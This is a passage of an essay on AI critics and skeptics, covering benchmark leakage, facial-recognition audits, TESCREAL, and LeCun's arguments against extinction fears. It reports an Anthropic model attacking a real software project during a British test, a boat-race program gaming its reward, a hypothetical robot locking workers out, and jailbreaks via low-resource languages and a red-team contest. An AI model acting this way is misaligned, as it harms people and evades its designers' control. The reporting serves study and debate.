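Kapoor and Narayanan's best-known study, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), explains how a system can look much better than it is. Researchers normally train a model on one set of cases and test it on another. Leakage occurs when information from the test gets into the training, as if students had seen the exam questions. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of this error from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars. The four that claimed complex models beat older statistical methods all contained leakage, and the advantage vanished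 once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it. By 2024 their count had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. The study concerned scientists, who often publish their data and code. Companies that sell predictions usually publish neither, so the same mistake would be much harder for outsiders to spot.

### Release without outside testing

Deborah Raji learned as an intern that AI systems need outside tests. In 2017 she was helping the company Clarifai train a filter for explicit images, which wrongly flagged people of colour far more often than white people. The pornography in the training data showed a wider range of people than the stock photographs used as examples of safe images, so the model associated dark skin with explicit content. She told the company, but it kept using the model, according to Innovators Under 35.

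A year later, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of three companies' software for guessing gender from a photograph. They tested it on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

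| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved, and they did better than the newcomers. Public embarrassment probably helped, though the comparison can't rule out that they would have improved anyway.

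Guessing gender is also a different task from identifying a suspect, where a mistake can put someone in jail. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST found that many identification algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although the best showed little difference. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches. Raji had warned TIME about such arrests, and about companies that choose a benchmark because it "tells a very nice, clean story".

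Chowdhury wants many more people to do the testing. In August 2023 she helped organise a public contest in Las Vegas, with White House support, in which hackers won points for making chatbots break their rules. The winner got one to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. TIME put the attendance at some 4,000, but the organisers later counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. About 15% of the conversations exposed a fault, so outsiders could still find faults in a short session after the companies had done their own tests. The 15% figure doesn't measure how often chatbots fail in normal use, because the participants were trying to make them fail.

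Outside testers still depend on the companies' goodwill. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Kapoor helps to produce, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about the data, labour and computing they use and the effects of their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Developers did not become more accountable as their models became far more capable over that period.

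### TESCREAL

DAIR's second track of research examines why technologists want to build AGI. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements differ, but Gebru and Torres see in them the same hope that technology will transform humanity and fill the future with an enormous number of flourishing people. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) traces several of these ideas to twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading eugenicist.

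Gebru and Torres object on moral grounds that people who count all those future lives can excuse almost any harm now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has offered 10<sup>16</sup> future lives as a conservative estimate. If each counts as much as a life today, then cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> lives. That tiny gain in safety would offset 100 million deaths. Few longtermists would accept that conclusion in practice, and many add rules against doing harm, but Gebru and Torres are right that the calculation contains no such limit.

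The argument is much weaker as a reply to Hinton or Bengio. An idea can have ugly origins and still be true, and neither man's case depends on distant generations. If the chance of extinction within 30 years is 10%, Hinton's lower figure, the expected loss is some 800 million people already alive. The label also covers both people racing to build AGI and people like Yudkowsky who want to stop them. Gebru and Torres have a better argument about engineering, which Yudkowsky could accept. They say nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything, because a test needs a stated purpose and known conditions of use.

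### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Perrigo writes in *Margaret Mitchell*, an entry for another 2023 TIME list, that Mitchell believes talk of AI ending the world helps the companies that promote it. Such talk makes their products sound impressive, and treating the machine as the threat makes the companies look less responsible for what they do. The pause letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of its warnings. Mitchell and her three co-authors on that paper answered within days that the letter ignored exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power. A speaker said more bluntly that "we neglect the now" while presenting a DAIR project on the Austrian channel dorftv.

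Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, a total of 10,800 people from the United States and Britain read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe worried more about it, but no less about immediate harms. Every group was more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

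This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one AI danger at a time. But foundations have limited money and legislative committees have limited time, so they have to choose between dangers in a way that survey participants don't. The experiments also could not show how years of such headlines affect which stories newspapers choose. Politico reported in October 2023 that a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk was helping to pay for AI advisers in congressional offices, which lends some support to the charge as it applies to lawmakers' time.

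However, the laws of the period do not show a simple trade-off. President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports on the most powerful models and directed agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, which set back both efforts. The charge is plausible for particular budgets and meetings, but nobody has shown that it holds overall.

### The critics in 2025 and 2026

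Bender has not softened her criticism. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a range of unrelated technologies, and that those who promise paradise and those who predict extinction exaggerate in the same way. They urge readers to ask what a product automates, who gains from it and how it was tested, and to refuse or ridicule it if the answers are poor. These are good questions whatever AI can do, but the ridicule has aged badly where it assumes that the systems can't do the work.

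The others' complaints about data, pay and testing do not rely on that assumption. A labeller in Nairobi earns the same wage whether or not the model understands anything, and a more capable model gives its owners more of the power that worries Chowdhury. Birhane now leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, according to Tech Policy Press' *Abeba Birhane*. Gebru wants small organisations to build models for particular tasks. DAIR's *Timnit Gebru* describes the approach she opposes as "one giant model for everything". A large American health foundation supports her institute (RWJF's *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025)).

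Mitchell has moved closer to the people who fear a loss of control. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people rise with every decision a user hands over to a system, and are greatest when the system can write and run its own code without limits. They reached this view by comparing the benefits and harms of agents at different levels of autonomy, without forecasting superintelligence.

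In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed alternative to the loss-of-control argument. They treat inventing a method, building useful products and changing how organisations work as separate steps, the last of which is slow. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that rapid progress in the laboratory need not mean rapid change outside it, and that people will have time to fix what goes wrong. They also distinguish intelligence from power, since a system can do only what people give it access to do. They would rather make society resilient, with better monitoring and defences against misuse, than restrict who can build AI.

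The 2026 results have not refuted this, because the two authors allowed for fast gains in ability. Their argument is weaker for AI agents, which can act over the internet without waiting for any institution to reorganise, as an Anthropic model did in the British test that went wrong. If AI also does the work of fitting itself into organisations, the historical delays may shrink. In August 2026, Narayanan was still less concerned about thinking machines than about what AI reveals about people's own ability to think, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*.

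He and Kapoor nevertheless agree on some points with forecasters who expect AI to overtake people within a few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two groups agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should have to accept more transparency and auditing. They also agreed that a strong form of AGI, if built and deployed within the next decade, would not be a normal technology.

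## LeCun's case against the alarm, and the honorees in neither camp

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to correct AI. LeCun goes further and calls the fear of extinction "preposterous". In his 2023 interview with TIME, he said he thought Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio were wrong. He argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He also argued that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jets, and that developers can give a system objectives it cannot break. LeCun worked for Meta at the time and admitted that this influenced his opinion to some extent.

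### The "off-ramp"

LeCun told TIME that language models are "an off-ramp" on the highway towards truly intelligent machines. He thought that making them bigger and training them on more data would never produce human intelligence. *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’* (Kahn, 2023) reports that he had also predicted developers would almost completely abandon language models within a few years.

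His main reason is that text holds too little information about the world. In a second interview with TIME, in January 2024, he estimated that a language model learns from about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, of two bytes each, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries some 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore received 16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, nearly 60 times as much as the model. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what people see in one second repeats the second before, and children born blind acquire common sense without any of this data.

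LeCun said in the same interview that language models could not really reason or invent new things. That is untrue of the models of 2026. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He found it with Claude, the company's language model, and guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with further computer checks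 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, since nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

Language models have also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

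A narrower version of LeCun's claim still holds. He was talking about more size and more data, whereas developers have also used reinforcement learning and given models tools such as proof checkers. Mathematics suits this approach because a computer can verify the answers. Physical tasks are harder. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, the firm reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). Other methods may work better for physical tasks.

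LeCun is now pursuing an alternative to language models at his own company. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called him in November 2025 to urge him to stay, but he left and unveiled Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs the next month. By March 2026 it had raised $1.03 billion, according to TIME. The company is developing world models, which learn to predict what will happen in physical surroundings. An early step towards them was I-JEPA, a program that Meta released in 2023. During training, researchers hide parts of an image, and the program predicts an abstract description of each missing part rather than its individual pixels. LeCun has yet to show that world models can overtake language models.

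Kahn reports that LeCun agreed with people who called language models unsafe, since the models were hard to control and perhaps no guardrail on them would hold. But LeCun was not worried, because he thought they were "not the future". If they do reach human-level ability, his judgement that they are unsafe becomes a reason for alarm.

### Orangutans and jets

LeCun told TIME that "there's no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over". He thinks evolution gave the drive to dominate to species that live in hierarchical groups, such as humans. Orangutans are clever but live mostly alone, and he says they have no wish to dominate anyone. In his view, AI systems would have only the goals people gave them.

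When he repeated this in 2024, his interviewer, Billy Perrigo, replied that this was why humans were the dominant species and orangutans were not. A stronger reply is that people have brought all three orangutan species close to extinction without wanting to dominate them, largely by clearing forests for timber and palm oil.

Russell made the general point to LeCun in a public argument on Facebook in 2019, using his example of the coffee-fetching robot. LeCun answered that only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards, and that the robot would have no reason to resist being switched off once it had delivered the coffee. He thereby conceded that it has a reason to resist until then. LeCun is right that intelligence alone does not produce ambition, but the argument about loss of control requires only a goal and an obstacle, so his case depends on the safeguards.

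He also argues that if someone deliberately built a harmful AI, smarter, good AI systems would take it down, as police and armies deal with criminals and enemies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun, who wants companies to release their models openly, replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. He added that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

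LeCun compared AI to jet airliners. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people on board. Airliners became safe through decades of careful work, and he expects the same of AI. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that this process of trial and error had killed thousands of passengers.

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, illustrates both sides of this argument. It entered service in 1952 after extensive testing, but two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure thousands of times, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue. Later designs avoided the fault. Engineers survived to learn from the crashes, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone.

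LeCun answered that people are not stupid enough to give great power to systems they have not tested in isolation. But in the British cybersecurity test, the testers had not isolated the Anthropic model, and it attacked a real software project. That failure fits LeCun's picture of early mistakes that engineers can study, but not his confidence that people will test systems in isolation.

### Objectives that a system cannot break

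LeCun's most original argument is a design for AI, which he set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system considers several possible actions, and its world model predicts the outcome of each. Another component scores each outcome by how close it is to what the designers want. The system rules out any action whose predicted outcome breaks a constraint, then carries out the remaining action with the best score. The designers fix the constraints, so training cannot weaken them.

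Suppose a warehouse robot has to deliver a box. Its cost function is the delivery time, and its constraint is to stay at least one metre away from people.

| Plan | Predicted time | Predicted distance from nearest person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the packing area | 2 minutes | 0.5 metres | Ruled out |
| Drive along the wall | 4 minutes | 2 metres | Chosen |
| Drive around the building | 7 minutes | 10 metres | Allowed, but slower |

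This has an advantage over a language model, whose training makes harmful outputs less likely but does not check each one against a fixed rule. However, the robot can check only what it predicts will happen. If a worker unexpectedly steps back towards the wall, the robot may hit them even though its plan obeyed the constraint.

The constraint may also be badly written. Suppose the robot can lock the door to the packing area while the workers are on their break, then drive through the empty room in 3 minutes. Nobody is within 8 metres, so this plan satisfies the constraint. It also beats the 4-minute route, so the robot locks the workers out. The designers can add a rule against locking doors, but only if they think of the problem first.

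Real programs have exploited objectives in this way. In WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), Scharre describes a program that played a simulated boat race. It circled through the same gate repeatedly instead of finishing, because that earned more points.

LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is easier than people think because it resembles writing laws. But legislators rewrite laws after people find loopholes, and the police can usually overpower someone who breaks them. A system more capable than its designers would find more loopholes and be harder to overpower. The design makes control depend on the predictions and constraints, which engineers can at least inspect, but it does not solve the problem of control.

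### Facebook's hate-speech figures

LeCun told TIME that Facebook's automatic detection rate for hate speech had been about 25% five years earlier and that the share "taken down automatically" had reached 95% in 2022. He credited large multilingual language models, which need fewer examples in each language.

These figures match what Facebook calls its proactive rate. Of the hate speech Facebook acted on, this is the share it found before any user reported it. The rate excludes hate speech that nobody found. If users post 2,000 hateful messages and Facebook acts on 100 of them, 95 found by software and 5 reported by users, the proactive rate is 95%, although Facebook has missed 95% of the hateful messages.

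The true gap may have been about that large. In October 2021, The Wall Street Journal published estimates made that March by Facebook employees, who calculated that the company was removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views. Facebook replied that the better measure was prevalence, the share of all views on the site that are of hate speech. That had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 5 in every 10,000. The company also pointed out that it shows suspect posts to fewer people without removing them.

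Prevalence is a better measure, and its fall suggests that Facebook's methods were working. But the average across the site can be low even if hate speech is common in a country whose language the software handles poorly. Neither figure counts harmless posts removed by mistake. In January 2025, Meta said its filters had made too many such mistakes, and that for less serious violations it would wait for users to report a post. LeCun's figures are evidence that detection improved, but they do not show that Facebook found most of the hate speech on its site.

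### Seven Thinkers in neither camp

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told TIME in 2023 that accidents with armed AI "will happen". Such accidents require neither superintelligence nor a system with goals of its own. Scharre wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but he feared an arms race and thought some systems might be too dangerous to build. He has since discussed a "flash war" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. In a flash war, opposing systems escalate a conflict too fast for people to control it. Automated trading caused something similar on the American stock market in 2010, but an exchange can halt trading, and nobody can halt a war in the same way. The risk of a flash war is therefore a serious problem for LeCun's plan to set good AI against bad AI.

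Yi Zeng is close to Hinton on extinction but emphasizes international institutions more. In July 2023 he told the United Nations Security Council that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humans", as *Yi Zeng (AI researcher)* records, and that humans must always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. He joined the UN's advisory body on AI that autumn. Its proposals led the General Assembly to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in 2025. In China he is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and sits on a national committee on AI governance, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. His career suggests that worry about extinction extends beyond Silicon Valley, though his positions do not show how much he influences Chinese policy.

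Fei-Fei Li puts the responsibility on people. A 2024 interview with her is titled *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*. That August, she opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models because she thought it would damage open research. She then helped lead the group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called for outside testing and recommended that lawmakers consider harms that had not happened yet. Her view of language models is closer to LeCun's. She told TIME in 2026 that no amount of reading about basketball teaches anyone to take a free throw, and that models trained mostly on text have a similar problem. The TIME profile is about her company, World Labs, and does not discuss risk. World Labs raised $1 billion in February, and its investors include TIME's owner, Marc Benioff.

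Yejin Choi studies common sense and moral norms in AI. She told TIME in 2023 that training models through human feedback was "a sort of patchwork or whack-a-mole at scale", because a cleverly worded request could still produce a bad answer. Her criticism supports LeCun's complaint about language models, but she also doubted that any single objective could suit people with very different values, which is a problem for his alternative. She has continued that work at Stanford. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which she wrote with Sorensen and others, distinguishes three kinds of model: one that presents the range of reasonable answers, one that a user can steer towards a particular outlook, and one whose answers match the spread of opinion in a population. The choice between them is partly political, so engineers cannot settle it alone.

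Pushmeet Kohli led the science programme and a safety team at Google DeepMind. According to TIME's *Pushmeet Kohli*, he worked on problems that arise when companies deploy models, while his colleague Legg thought about AGI, and he believed AI would solve more problems than it created. His team has since built AlphaEvolve, which Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* lists among its agents based on language models. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. In 2025 it found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 grids of numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than the method mathematicians had relied on since 1969. Such discoveries count against LeCun's description of language models as an "off-ramp" and in favour of Kohli's optimism about science, but they have no bearing on whether people could control a more capable system.

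Kalika Bali works on languages that AI developers have neglected. Only about 10% of India's 1.4 billion people speak English, according to Microsoft, her employer, and she objects that most of the internet is in English. On a Microsoft Research podcast in 2024, she recalled that nobody used to publish papers only on Indian languages. Her work is mainly about who benefits from AI, but neglecting these languages can also weaken AI safeguards. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got past the model's defences 79% of the time. People who worry about misuse therefore also have a reason to support her work.

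Shakir Mohamed co-founded the Deep Learning Indaba, which trains and connects AI researchers across Africa. He warned in TIME's *Shakir Mohamed* that technology easily does harm when its makers leave out the people it affects. He gave the example of Peru in 1998, where scientists used new methods to forecast the El Niño weather pattern but did not know how to explain the forecast to the fishing industry, which often misread or ignored it. The example suggests that better predictions alone will not make AI safe, though it does not settle whether AI could escape control. Mohamed is still a research director at Google DeepMind and works on participation and responsibility, according to the Royal Society's *Shakir Mohamed*.
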